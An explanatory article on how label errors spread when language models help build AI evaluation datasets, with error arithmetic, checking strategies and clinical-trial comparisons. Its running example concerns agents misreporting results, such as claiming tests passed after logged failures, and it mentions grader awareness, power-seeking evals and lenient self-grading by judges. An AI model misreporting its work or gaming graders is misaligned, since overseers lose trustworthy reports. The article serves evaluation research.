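# How errors spread when AI helps build the datasets used to evaluate AI

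## How AI-assisted evaluation data is made and checked

Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a set of items, such as questions or documents, a reference label for each item (the answer the benchmark treats as correct), and a rule for scoring a system's answers. People used to write most of the items and labels. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of that work, and people check some or all of the output. If a wrong label gets past the checks, systems lose points for answering correctly and gain points for repeating the mistake.

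### Origins and present extent

An early example is the Advanced AI Risk dataset, which Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022 with the paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. It contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including inclination to seek wealth and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. Language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

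*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 project of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, re-examined the dataset and found that some items were missing answer choices and others had no question. The human-written and model-written questions also gave very different results. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, chose the power-seeking answer in 25% of the human-written questions on that topic and 88% of the model-written ones. The gap alone does not show which set was at fault, and the project found defects in both. A second model graded the questions for quality and scored the model-written ones higher, at 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2.

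Scarce expert time explains much of the spread since then. In medicine, a single label may require a physician to read a patient's chart and exercise clinical judgement, so datasets that physicians label in full tend to be small, as Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. Safety researchers face a similar constraint. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source tool of the same name that uses models to write and score tests of behaviour. They note that hand-built tests take a great deal of researcher time and can go stale when the items leak into training data or models become too capable for them. In a few days, they used Bloom to design and generate tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models.

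The need for harder tests adds to the pressure to use AI in building them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring what Matters* that standard benchmarks are quickly saturating, meaning leading systems score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024, 31.2% used LLM-generated items, and 17.1% used an LLM judge, a model that grades another model's output, for at least part of the scoring.

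Later figures for LLM judges are much higher. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges. Among those from 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge with human ratings. The survey itself relied on language models to extract these facts from the papers. When people checked a sample of 110 papers, the models had missed no use of an LLM judge, but about one in six of the papers marked as using one did not. The 46% may therefore be a little high, although a later filter removed many of the papers that did not belong in the survey.

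Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that the "truth value" behind a score is typically the output of an automated labeller or an LLM judge. One of their cases, AIR 2024, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. AI models wrote most of its prompts, people reviewed them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. Developers use similar methods to test their own products. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had used a tool called Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model stages scenarios and another scores the transcripts.

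### An example: 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 transcripts of AI agents at work. Each transcript records the user's request, the files the agent changed, the commands it ran, the output it received and what it told the user at the end. The laboratory wants to label each transcript "yes" or "no" for whether the agent deceived its user. Under its working definition, an agent deceives its user if it tells them something false when the transcript shows it had enough evidence to know it was false. For example, an agent meets this definition if it reports "all tests passed" after its own log showed two failures.

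The laboratory can use the share of "yes" labels to estimate how often these agents deceive. It can also use the labelled transcripts to test a monitor, a program for detecting deception, by counting how often the monitor's output matches the label.

Current practice is close to this invented example. For the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, full transcripts from training and a description of "grader awareness", which means that a model reasons about whatever will grade its work. Opus 4.8 labeled each transcript yes or no, and Anthropic reported the resulting rates.

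### Where a model can act, and what goes wrong

A pipeline is the sequence of steps that models, scripts or people carry out to turn raw material into reference labels. Models can act at six points in the example pipeline, though few real pipelines use them at all six.

**Choosing or writing items.** The laboratory may pick transcripts from real use, or have one model invent tasks and play the user while the agent works. A mistake here produces an item that cannot test what it should, such as a task in which the agent never reports back and so has no chance to deceive anyone. Results also depend on which model plays the user. When Gupta and colleagues compared models in that role, GPT-5 barely drew out a trait that the researchers had deliberately given to the model under test, though other models drew it out easily.

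**Extracting facts.** A model next lists what each agent claimed and what its logs show. It may misread a log, invent a test result or leave out an important line. Omissions can also come from an earlier step. In part of their survey, Yang and colleagues found that people recorded an average of 13.86 data points per paper, while the model recorded 4.31. They traced the shortfall to the software that converted the papers to plain text for the model, which had lost most of the tables.

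**Applying a scoring rule.** A script may then combine the facts, marking "yes" for deception if a claim is false and the agent had seen contrary evidence. Unlike a misread log, which affects one transcript, a faulty rule affects every transcript of a certain kind. If the programmer forgets that agents sometimes correct themselves two messages later, the script will mark every agent that does so as deceptive.

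**Assigning the label.** When no rule can determine the label, a model reads the transcript and decides. An error at this step is a wrong label, such as "no" for an agent that did deceive. The 2022 dataset contained errors of this type. One model call wrote a question and another decided which choice displayed the behaviour under test, and the 2024 project found answer keys that pointed to the wrong choice.

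**Filtering.** Models often discard items that look unclear, irrelevant or too easy. Wrongly discarded items are harder to notice than wrongly kept ones because they don't appear in the finished dataset. If the laboratory's filter discards long transcripts as "confusing", and agents deceive more often in long tasks, the measured deception rate falls even though every remaining label is correct.

Researchers differ in how closely they check what a filter removed. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to cut 2,189 candidate articles to 522. Experts then reviewed all 522, but the reported check on the model's screening compared it with human labels for 50 articles. Yang and colleagues randomly selected 120 of their rejected papers and had two people review each one. Both reviewers agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. This check gives more information about wrongly discarded items, because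 every paper in the sample had been rejected.

**Judging answers.** The last step happens when the benchmark is in use. A monitor may answer in free text ("the agent overstated its results"), and an LLM judge must decide whether that counts as a "yes". A mistake here makes the score wrong without changing the reference label. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models against those labels. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and the next best reached 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging prompts in response to these two models' failures. Judges can also be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt named Claude as their author.

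### Ways of checking

A team that wants to check its labels has to decide which items to review and what to show the reviewer.

The most thorough option is to check every item. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, a model proposed topic tags and the researchers compared every tag with the paper's text. They also searched each paper for topics the model had missed, a step that reviewers skip if they only approve or reject the model's proposals. This is feasible for 257 papers, but checking 1,000 long agent transcripts this way could take weeks of skilled reading.

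Checking a random sample takes less work. The laboratory might check the labels on 100 of its 1,000 transcripts and use the share that are wrong to estimate the error rate in the other 900. It can correct the mistakes it finds, but the wrong labels in the unread transcripts remain.

The remaining option is for people to read only the items that a program or model has flagged. Anthropic describes Petri as working this way, with LLM judges scoring every conversation and passing the most concerning ones to people. This focuses reading time on transcripts that seem likely to contain problems, but people may never see a deceptive transcript that the judge scores as harmless.

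In dependent verification, the reviewer sees the proposed label and accepts or changes it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from survey research, where coders review codes already assigned to people's answers. The paper distinguishes undercorrection, where the reviewer leaves a wrong label in place, from overcorrection, where the reviewer changes a right one. In independent verification, a second party produces a label from the source without seeing the first label, and someone then compares the two.

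The second party can also be a model. Ye and colleagues used both methods on a medical benchmark, with models as the checkers. An auditing model first received each existing label, along with the facts and logic behind it, and checked for faults. A separate run of the same model then received only the patient's notes and the question, and worked out the answer afresh. The researchers hid the old label to prevent anchoring, the tendency of a suggested answer to influence judgement. The second run is independent only in the input it receives, and two runs of one model can still misread the same sentence in the same way.

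Either method can be used on any selection of items. The laboratory could have people confirm the model's label on all 1,000 transcripts or label a random 100 from scratch.

### Discrepancies and label errors

A discrepancy is a difference between two labels for one item, such as when the model marks a transcript "no" and a reviewer, working alone, marks it "yes". A label error is a reference label that differs from the truth, or one attached to a question that has no answer. A discrepancy shows that at least one of the two labels is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. Both can be wrong, for example when the transcript breaks off before the agent's final report and so supports neither "yes" nor "no".

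Human annotators disagree with each other often enough to affect how models are scored. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, two annotators gave the same answer on whether a paper dealt with text generation in 82% of cases. The models' combined answer matched the final human answer, in which a third person had settled any disputes, in 77%. Comparing the models with a single annotator and counting every mismatch as a model error would have blamed the models for some of the annotator's mistakes. Other mismatches depend on definitions. Gupta and colleagues examined the few transcripts on which their judge and the human labeller differed sharply, and found that some involved borderline behaviour that could be read in different ways. Such cases are common in deception. For example, an agent that says "the tests look good" after running half of them might or might not count as deceptive.

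Agreement between a model and a reviewer does not prove that a label is correct either. If both miss the same lie in a transcript, their labels match but are wrong. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may overstate label quality when all of them saw the same suggested label.

### Why clinical research is a useful comparison

Clinical researchers had this problem long before language models. In medical record abstraction, staff read patients' records and enter selected facts in a research database, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, when, and on what dose of which drug. In source data verification, trial sponsors pay people to compare the database with the original records. Abstraction resembles labelling agent transcripts because in both, someone reads a long, untidy record, applies a written definition and fills in a field.

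Clinical research data is a useful comparison because researchers have spent decades measuring how many entries are wrong and how many mistakes checking removes. Ye and colleagues describe systematic evidence as scarce for AI benchmarks in high-stakes fields. They study MedCalc-Bench, which is relevant to both areas because it is an AI benchmark whose builders used a model to extract facts from patient notes. The comparison is imperfect because a drug dose is usually written down somewhere, while deciding whether an agent was deceptive requires a judgement about what it had reason to know.

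### Four views on checking

There are four competing views on how a team should direct its checking effort. The first is that people should check a random sample and publish the error rate. The second is that every label needs an independent second label, with a person settling any differences. The third is that AI should pick out the labels most likely to be wrong and experts should review those. The fourth is that a team can leave the wrong labels in place and correct the score instead, using a smaller set of carefully checked items to estimate how much the errors have shifted it.

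## How errors add up across a pipeline

To choose among these four views, a team needs to know roughly how many wrong labels its pipeline produces and how many a given amount of checking would remove. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of both.

### From step errors to wrong labels

Suppose the laboratory's pipeline has three steps. A model extracts the facts and makes an error in 5% of transcripts. A script then compares the agents' claims with their logs and makes an error in 2%. A second model then assigns "yes" or "no" and makes an error in 3%.

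A transcript gets through without an error only if all three steps succeed. If the steps fail independently, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chances of success multiply:

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.903

The share of transcripts with at least one error is therefore 1 − 0.903, or about 9.7%, which is 97 of the 1,000. For any number of steps with error rates p₁, p₂, … pₖ, the formula is:

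share with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

When the rates are small, the result is close to their sum, which here is 10%. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a transcript twice if two steps went wrong. If the errors aren't independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 10%. It would be 5% if the later errors all fell on transcripts that the first step already got wrong, and 10% if no transcript had more than one error.

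Longer pipelines need very accurate steps. Six steps that each fail 3% of the time produce an error in 16.7% of transcripts. Keeping the total at 5% would require an error rate below 0.9% at each step.

Some of these errors do no harm because a later error cancels them. Suppose the extraction step overlooks a failed test, so the agent's false claim of success appears true, and the last step then marks the transcript "yes" by mistake. The label is still correct. If every step error reversed the yes/no answer, about 3 of the 1,000 transcripts would contain two errors that cancelled, leaving 94 wrong labels instead of 97. Errors cancel less often when a label has many possible values, such as a date or dose, because a second mistake seldom produces the correct one. An error can also have no effect, as when the extraction step misquotes a claim that was true either way. There may therefore be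 fewer than 97 wrong labels, but the calculations below assume 97.

### When one fault spoils many labels

So far, each transcript has had a small, independent chance of error. But a fault in a shared step, such as a script that misses agents' corrections, can make many labels wrong at once. If 60 honest agents correct themselves, the script will mislabel all 60.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used models' right and wrong answers to pick out suspicious items for people to review, and traced many of the wrong labels to faults of this kind. Some dataset builders had used mechanical labelling rules that counted surface compliance as a good response. Others had copied labels from an older dataset without rechecking them, so any errors in the old labels carried over to the new dataset.

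A single setting can have a similar effect on scores even when the labels are correct. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The code for one of them, RedSage-Bench, cut off each response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the code cut off its responses before the answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

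Shared faults can also make a dataset look worse than it is. In an audit of *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one of the researchers labelled 420 items without seeing the automated results. The researcher's labels differed from the automated ones on 42 items. Software had failed to extract a response properly in 40 of those cases, mostly in a single experiment, and only one item had a genuine label error.

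A shared fault is often easier to repair than scattered ones. Correcting the script fixes all 60 labels at once, whereas reviewers would have to find them one by one. The US Census Bureau came to favour fixing errors at their source after its 1980 census. According to its *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* (1993), relying on inspection and repair "had not been completely successful", so for 1990 the Bureau focused more on training staff, measuring their work as they did it and telling them the results. In the example, reducing the extraction step's error rate from 5% to 2% would cut wrong labels from 97 to 68 before reviewers read any transcripts.

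### How many wrong labels remain after checking

The residual error rate is the share of labels that are still wrong after all checking is done. For a random sample it depends on four quantities:

- **e** is the share of labels that are wrong before checking, here 0.097.
- **c**, the coverage, is the share of all labels that a person inspects.
- **s**, the catch rate, is the share of inspected wrong labels that the person corrects.
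- **o**, the overcorrection rate, is the share of inspected correct labels that the person makes wrong.

Reviewers who choose labels at random see a share c of the wrong ones and correct a share s of those. They therefore remove cs of the wrong labels and leave e(1 − cs). They also see a share c of the correct labels, which make up 1 − e of the dataset, and spoil a share o of those. Adding the two parts gives:

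residual error rate = e(1 − cs) + (1 − e)co

The next formula covers reviewers who read only the labels that a program has flagged. Flag recall, r, is the share of wrong labels that the program flags, and it replaces c in the first term. In the second term, the share of correct labels that the program flags, f, replaces c:

residual error rate = e(1 − rs) + (1 − e)fo

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the wrong labels they inspect and make 2% of the correct ones wrong. These values are illustrative, and measured catch rates vary with the task and with what the reviewer sees. The laboratory considers checking a random 10% of the labels, only the flagged labels, or all of them. Its flags mark 60% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones.

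| Scheme | Labels inspected | Original errors left | Errors added by reviewers | Wrong labels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 100 | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Flagged labels | 103 | 56 | 1 | 57 |
| Every label | 1,000 | 29 | 18 | 47 |

Reading the flagged items removes a net 40 wrong labels, while nearly the same amount of reading on a random sample removes a net 5. Reading everything removes a net 50 but takes almost ten times as much work as reading the flagged items. The flags don't have to be very good to beat random sampling. Even if their recall were only 30%, reading the flagged items would leave about 78 wrong labels, compared with 92 for the random sample.

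Checking every label does relatively poorly because 903 of the 1,000 labels were already correct, and reviewers make 18 of those wrong. If the program flagged more than about 75% of the wrong labels while still flagging 5% of the correct ones, checking only the flagged labels would leave fewer errors than checking every label.

Suppose a fraction e of the labels are wrong, and a reviewer corrects a wrong label with probability s and changes a correct label to a wrong one with probability o. Reviewing a randomly chosen label then removes an error with probability es and adds one with probability (1 − e)o. These are equal when e = o/(s + o), which is about 2.8% for these reviewers. If fewer than 2.8% of the labels were wrong at the start, reviewing a random sample or the whole dataset would add more errors than it removed, on average. The error rate among flagged labels is well above that threshold,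 with 58 of the 103 wrong.

Repeated checking has the same limit. Manufacturers often inspect each critical part, such as an aircraft component, several times, and *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures* (Duffuaa and Khan, 2005) models how inspectors' mistakes affect such a plan. In the transcript example, applying the formula again for each full review leaves 47 wrong labels after one round, 33 after two and 29 after three. Further rounds would bring the number closer to 28 but never below it, because at that point reviewers would add as many errors as they removed. This calculation assumes that later reviewers are no more likely than usual to overlook errors that earlier ones missed. If they are more likely to, more errors would remain.

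The comparison also holds the catch rate and overcorrection rate fixed. Duffuaa and Khan point out that inspectors' error rates change with fatigue, working conditions and the time allowed. Someone who reads 1,000 long transcripts may check each one less well than someone who reads 100, which would reduce the benefit of reading everything.

Checking more of the dataset also helps less when reviewers miss many errors. If they caught only 30% of the wrong labels, checking a tenth of the dataset would leave 96 wrong and checking all of it would leave 86. In clinical trials, an earlier review found, on moderate to low-quality evidence, that different monitoring strategies probably gave similar results, including strategies that checked much less data. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, suggest that this may be because checking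 misses so many errors that doing less of it makes little difference. They could not confirm this directly, since none of the 28 articles in their own review had measured the accuracy of source data verification against the truth.

### Measuring the error rate and repairing the labels

Checking a random sample corrects few labels, but it lets the laboratory estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, because every label had the same chance of selection. The estimate can be rough, as Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) showed for a dataset of 1,000 items in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. At 95% confidence, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the estimated error rate is 5%, and about 5.5 points if it is 10%. Doubling the sample to 200 narrows these margins to 2.75 and 3.75 points. If 97 of the 1,000 labels were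 wrong, a laboratory that checked 100 labels could therefore reasonably estimate the error rate at 5% or 15%.

Most dataset builders don't publish such an estimate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed dataset papers and found that only 18% of those that used human annotators reported an error rate. The reported rates were based on a median sample of 200 items. The review recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

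Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate as well. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, give a standard formula for the defect rate that a fallible inspector will appear to find. In the notation used here, it is:

apparent error rate = se + o(1 − e)

Reviewers with a catch rate of 70% and an overcorrection rate of 2% would on average report an error rate of 8.6% when the true rate is 9.7%. A larger sample would make this figure more precise but would not remove the bias. At low error rates, the same reviewers would overstate the rate, reporting an average of 2% for a dataset with no wrong labels. If the laboratory knows the catch and overcorrection rates, it can solve the equation for e, the true error rate.

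Flags do not give the dataset's error rate. In the example, 58 of the 103 flagged labels are wrong, a flag precision of 56%. This is much higher than 9.7% because the program picked out labels that looked suspicious. The flags do not give the total number of wrong labels either. The dataset would contain 58 wrong labels if the program had flagged all of them, but 580 if it had flagged one in ten.

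Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference label, and an automated checker looked for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed label errors in 238, or 23.8%, and found that 653 were false alarms. The researchers present the 23.8% as the precision of the flag and warn against reading it as the benchmarks' error rate. For the same reason, Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling for measuring a dataset's quality, even though automatic error detection can reduce the work of correcting it.

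To repair labels efficiently and also measure the errors that remain, the laboratory has to sample the unflagged labels too. Of these 897 labels, 39 are wrong, so a random 100 would contain about four wrong labels. If perfect reviewers found exactly four, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 10%, so between 10 and 89 of the unflagged labels could be wrong. The extra sample doubles the reading but gives only a rough estimate, because the remaining errors are rare in a large group.

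*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example of what a team can miss by checking only positive labels. A language model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Someone who checked only the postings labelled "remote" would have found very few mistakes. But the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers had listed as remote, and these roughly 2,600 postings were scattered among some 33,000 labelled "not remote". The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that the model had caught. A laboratory that checks only the transcripts marked "yes" for deception could similarly miss deceptive transcripts marked "no".

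Farahat's solution is to sample both groups and to read most heavily where missed cases are likely. This takes more work than checking only the positive labels, and mistakes in the check matter more. In the largest group of postings labelled "not remote", one reading could stand for 300 records, so one misjudgement counted 300 times.

### When a sample contains no errors

When reviewers find no errors in a random sample, the dataset may still contain some, but the result limits how high the error rate can plausibly be. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% at an error rate of 3%, and smaller at higher rates. If all 100 labels are correct, the laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 3%.

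If a sample of n labels contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug safety specialists use it when a trial has found no cases of a particular side effect. The exact limit is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. At 99% confidence, a sample of 100 labels with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 4.5%.

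The rule assumes that reviewers would have noticed any error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If reviewers catch 70% of wrong labels, the chance that a sampled label is wrong and they notice it is 0.7e, so the limit for 100 labels rises from 2.95% to 2.95% ÷ 0.7, or about 4.2%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the laboratory would need to find no errors in about 300 labels if its reviewers caught every error, or in about 430 if they caught 70%.

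The rule of three does not apply when people have checked the whole dataset. In the *MIRROR* experiment with most of the parsing failures, people verified all 220 items and found no genuine label errors, so any that remain would have to be ones the reviewers missed.

### Acceptance sampling and average outgoing quality

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they decide whether a batch of goods is good enough to use. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample from the batch and accepts the batch unless the sample has more than a set number of defects. The US military used the method to check equipment on delivery, and Klie and colleagues propose using it for datasets.

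Deciding whether a batch passes usually takes fewer inspections than estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, in which 6.4% of sentences contain an annotation error. Under a strict standard, which treated an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, the simulated inspection checked sentences one at a time and stopped once the result was clear enough. It needed about 92 sentences on average and nearly always rejected the dataset. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803 sentences.

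Some manufacturers inspect the whole of every rejected batch and replace the defective parts. Average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the average share of defects left after this process, so a lower figure is better. If inspectors make no mistakes and replace every defect they find, rejected batches end up with no defects. Accepted batches keep the defects outside the sample. For batches of N items, a sample of n and a probability Pₐ that a batch passes, this gives:

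AOQ = Pₐ × e × (N − n)/N

*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute NIST, works through an example in which inspectors take 52 items from each batch of 10,000 and accept the batch if they find no more than three defects. When 3% of items are defective, 93% of batches pass, and the average outgoing quality (AOQ), the share of items still defective after inspection, is 2.8%. The AOQ peaks at 3.7% when 6% of items are defective, then falls because more batches fail and inspectors check every item in them. When 10% of items are defective, the AOQ is 2.2%, but inspectors examine an average of 7,779 items per batch.

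These figures hold only if inspectors make no mistakes. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, a 1974 doctoral dissertation, derived versions of the formulas for inspectors who do make mistakes. Hamidi and colleagues note that the effect of such mistakes on outgoing quality is still often overlooked.

Inspectors overlook some defects in the samples they check, which makes bad batches more likely to pass. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, gives an example from the US National Center for Health Statistics, where staff assign codes to medical records. Under a plan that samples 90 records and allows seven errors, a batch with 14% errors has a 5.3% chance of passing if the inspector catches every error. If the inspector misses half of them, the chance is 70.6%.

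Inspector error also means that a full inspection no longer removes every defect. It leaves the residual error rate for complete coverage, which is d = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)o. Labels in the sample end up with this rate whether or not the batch passes. Labels outside the sample keep the original rate e if the batch passes, and have rate d if it fails. The formula becomes:

AOQ = (n/N) × d + ((N − n)/N) × [Pₐ × e + (1 − Pₐ) × d]

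Here Pₐ depends on the apparent error rate, since inspectors can count only the defects they think they see.

Suppose the laboratory uses the NIST plan on its 1,000 transcripts, reading a sample of 52 and then all the rest if it finds more than three wrong labels. Perfect reviewers would accept about 24% of such datasets from the sample alone and leave an average of 22 wrong labels per dataset. Reviewers who catch 70% of wrong labels and spoil 2% of correct ones would accept about 34% and leave an average of 63. They would read about 680 transcripts on average, while the flagged scheme took 103 readings and left 57 wrong labels.

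The upper limit on the AOQ disappears too. With perfect reviewers, the average outgoing error rate under this plan stays below 4% however bad the original labels are. With the imperfect reviewers, a dataset with 30% of its labels wrong would almost always fail the test and be fully inspected, but about 10% of its labels would still be wrong afterwards.

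## The case for checking a random sample

Supporters of sampling accept that if the laboratory checks only 100 of its 1,000 transcripts, most of the wrong labels stay in the dataset. They think the main reason to check labels is to learn how many are wrong and why, and that the laboratory should use the time it saves to improve the pipeline, for example by writing a clearer definition of deception or repairing a script. Reading the other 900 transcripts would correct more labels in this dataset, but the next dataset would come from the same faulty pipeline. They also argue that a low rate of scattered errors seldom changes a study's conclusion, so a team that has measured a low rate can reasonably stop checking.

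Clinical trials have the best-developed version of this approach, risk-based monitoring. A trial's sponsor checks all of the few items that matter most, such as patients' consent, and a sample of the rest. It checks more at hospitals where early results are poor. Risk-based monitoring depends on the same claim as random sampling, that people can safely leave many records unread, though it doesn't choose records purely at random.

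### How regulators came to accept sampling

Sponsors used to send monitors to each hospital for source data verification, which can account for up to 30% of a trial's costs (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*).

Regulators had encouraged the practice. Many follow E6, a guideline on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The 1996 version described a general need for on-site monitoring but in "exceptional circumstances" allowed central monitoring, in which staff review the data without visiting hospitals. It did not prescribe a format for monitoring. But Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, argue that sponsors often misinterpreted it and made on-site checks routine even where they were unnecessary.

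In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency each published a paper on risk-based approaches. ICH followed with an addendum to E6 in 2016. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) summarises the new guidance as advice to make monitoring more effective and combine it with other measures.

The current version, E6(R3), explicitly allows monitors to use samples when they check trial data against source records, and the sample size may need to change in light of earlier results (ICH, 2026). Monitors should still verify the data that the sponsor's plan identifies as most critical. Sponsors no longer need exceptional circumstances to use central monitoring, and they can use it on its own. These provisions took effect in the European Union in July 2025.

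### The I-SPY COVID trial

Regulators accept sampling, but that does not show it is safe. The I-SPY COVID trial provides more direct evidence, because its organisers collected the data without source data verification and later had to verify a large part of it.

The trial tested 11 drug treatments and enrolled 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19. Monitors could not visit hospitals during the pandemic, so the organisers concentrated on recording the data correctly the first time. Staff completed a short daily checklist for each patient that covered specific complications, such as a blood clot in the lung. At some hospitals, software copied laboratory results and medications from patients' electronic records. A committee that included intensive-care doctors met regularly to review deaths and serious complications.

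After the organisers had closed every arm of the trial, a US government funder asked for conventional checking. Between June and December 2022, monitors checked 10,101 of the 44,486 forms (23%) against hospital records. During that period, 1,234 of the 340,532 fields on those forms changed (0.36%). Abbasi and colleagues compared the results for each drug before and after the checks and found that none of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 per changed field. The doctors' committee had cost less than $50,000 a year in salary support.

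Some of the changes did affect important data. Time to recovery was one of the trial's two main outcomes, and the recovery date changed for nine patients, by a median of two days and a maximum of seven. Monitors also asked hospitals to file 11 more reports of adverse events, meaning medical problems that arise during a trial. Nine were already recorded elsewhere in the database. The other two, a heart attack and a case of gastrointestinal bleeding, were new, although investigators judged that the study drug had caused neither.

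The 0.36% figure may not apply to other datasets, or even to the rest of this one. Hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check, so the checked forms were not a random sample. The figure also counts changes rather than errors. It leaves out any mistakes the monitors missed, and the accuracy of source data verification is largely unknown. It may also include changes staff made for other reasons during those months.

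The original data capture was also unusually structured. Recording on a checklist whether a patient had a blood clot leaves less room for error than summarising a long record. Automation may have helped too, since the error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29% at hospitals that adopted the automatic transfer.

The trial's conclusions were also hard to overturn. The organisers were looking for large benefits, and they stopped ten of the 11 treatments because a large benefit had become unlikely. Moving nine recovery dates by a few days could hardly have reversed those decisions, though it might matter in a trial with a narrow result. I-SPY COVID is therefore better evidence for spending on careful data collection than for sampling.

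### Comparing full and partial checking

In the German-led ADAMON study, Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At sites with extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At most sites with risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that each patient existed and had consented, then checked the remaining key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems.

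Independent auditors later examined the files of 1,618 patients without knowing which approach each site had used. They looked for major violations, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or failing to report a serious adverse event. They found at least one violation for 64.2% of patients at sites with extensive monitoring and 59.2% at sites with risk-adapted monitoring. After accounting for differences between trials and sites, the researchers found that the choice of approach had almost no effect. At the most favorable end of their 95% confidence interval, extensive monitoring reduced the share of patients with a violation by 8.2 percentage points. The result met the study's test for non-inferiority, which required that risk-adapted monitoring be worse by no more than a margin set in advance. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted monitoring.

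The smaller checks also showed accurately how common violations were. Monitors found them in 64.1% of the patients they fully checked under the risk-adapted approach and in 62.0% under the extensive one.

But the two approaches may have performed equally well because neither achieved much. The researchers saw no consistent fall in violations among later patients at a site, which they would have expected if monitoring had taught staff to avoid them. They partly blamed trial rules that were ambiguous or needlessly complicated. This supports the argument for improving the process, but ADAMON is weaker evidence about correcting labels, because a reviewer can change a wrong label, while a monitor cannot go back and perform a blood test that a hospital skipped.

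Extensive monitoring appeared to be better at getting serious adverse events reported. Of the events that sites had reported late or not at all, 18% remained unreported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the risk-adapted approach. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, so its result may not apply to them.

Tudur Smith and colleagues analysed a trial of 533 patients with advanced cancer twice, once with verified data and once with unverified data. After recruitment closed, monitors had checked the important data for every patient against hospital records and entered the results in a separate database. The main result, the hazard ratio for survival, was 1.18 with either dataset. This ratio compares the rate of death in the two treatment groups.

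To check this outcome, the researchers also obtained dates of death from the national register, and again got a hazard ratio of 1.18. This cost about £2,000, compared with an estimated £21,400 for having monitors verify the dates.

The result for tumour response did change. A clinician assesses response by deciding from CT scans whether the tumours have shrunk, grown or stayed about the same. The odds ratio in favour of the experimental treatment was 2.45 in the unverified data and 1.67 in the verified data. Much of the difference arose because each dataset included scans that the other lacked. But even among the 460 scans classified in both datasets, 62 (13.5%) were classified differently. The verified data was not necessarily closer to the truth, since the monitors had missed 35 scans and failed to notice four ineligible patients.

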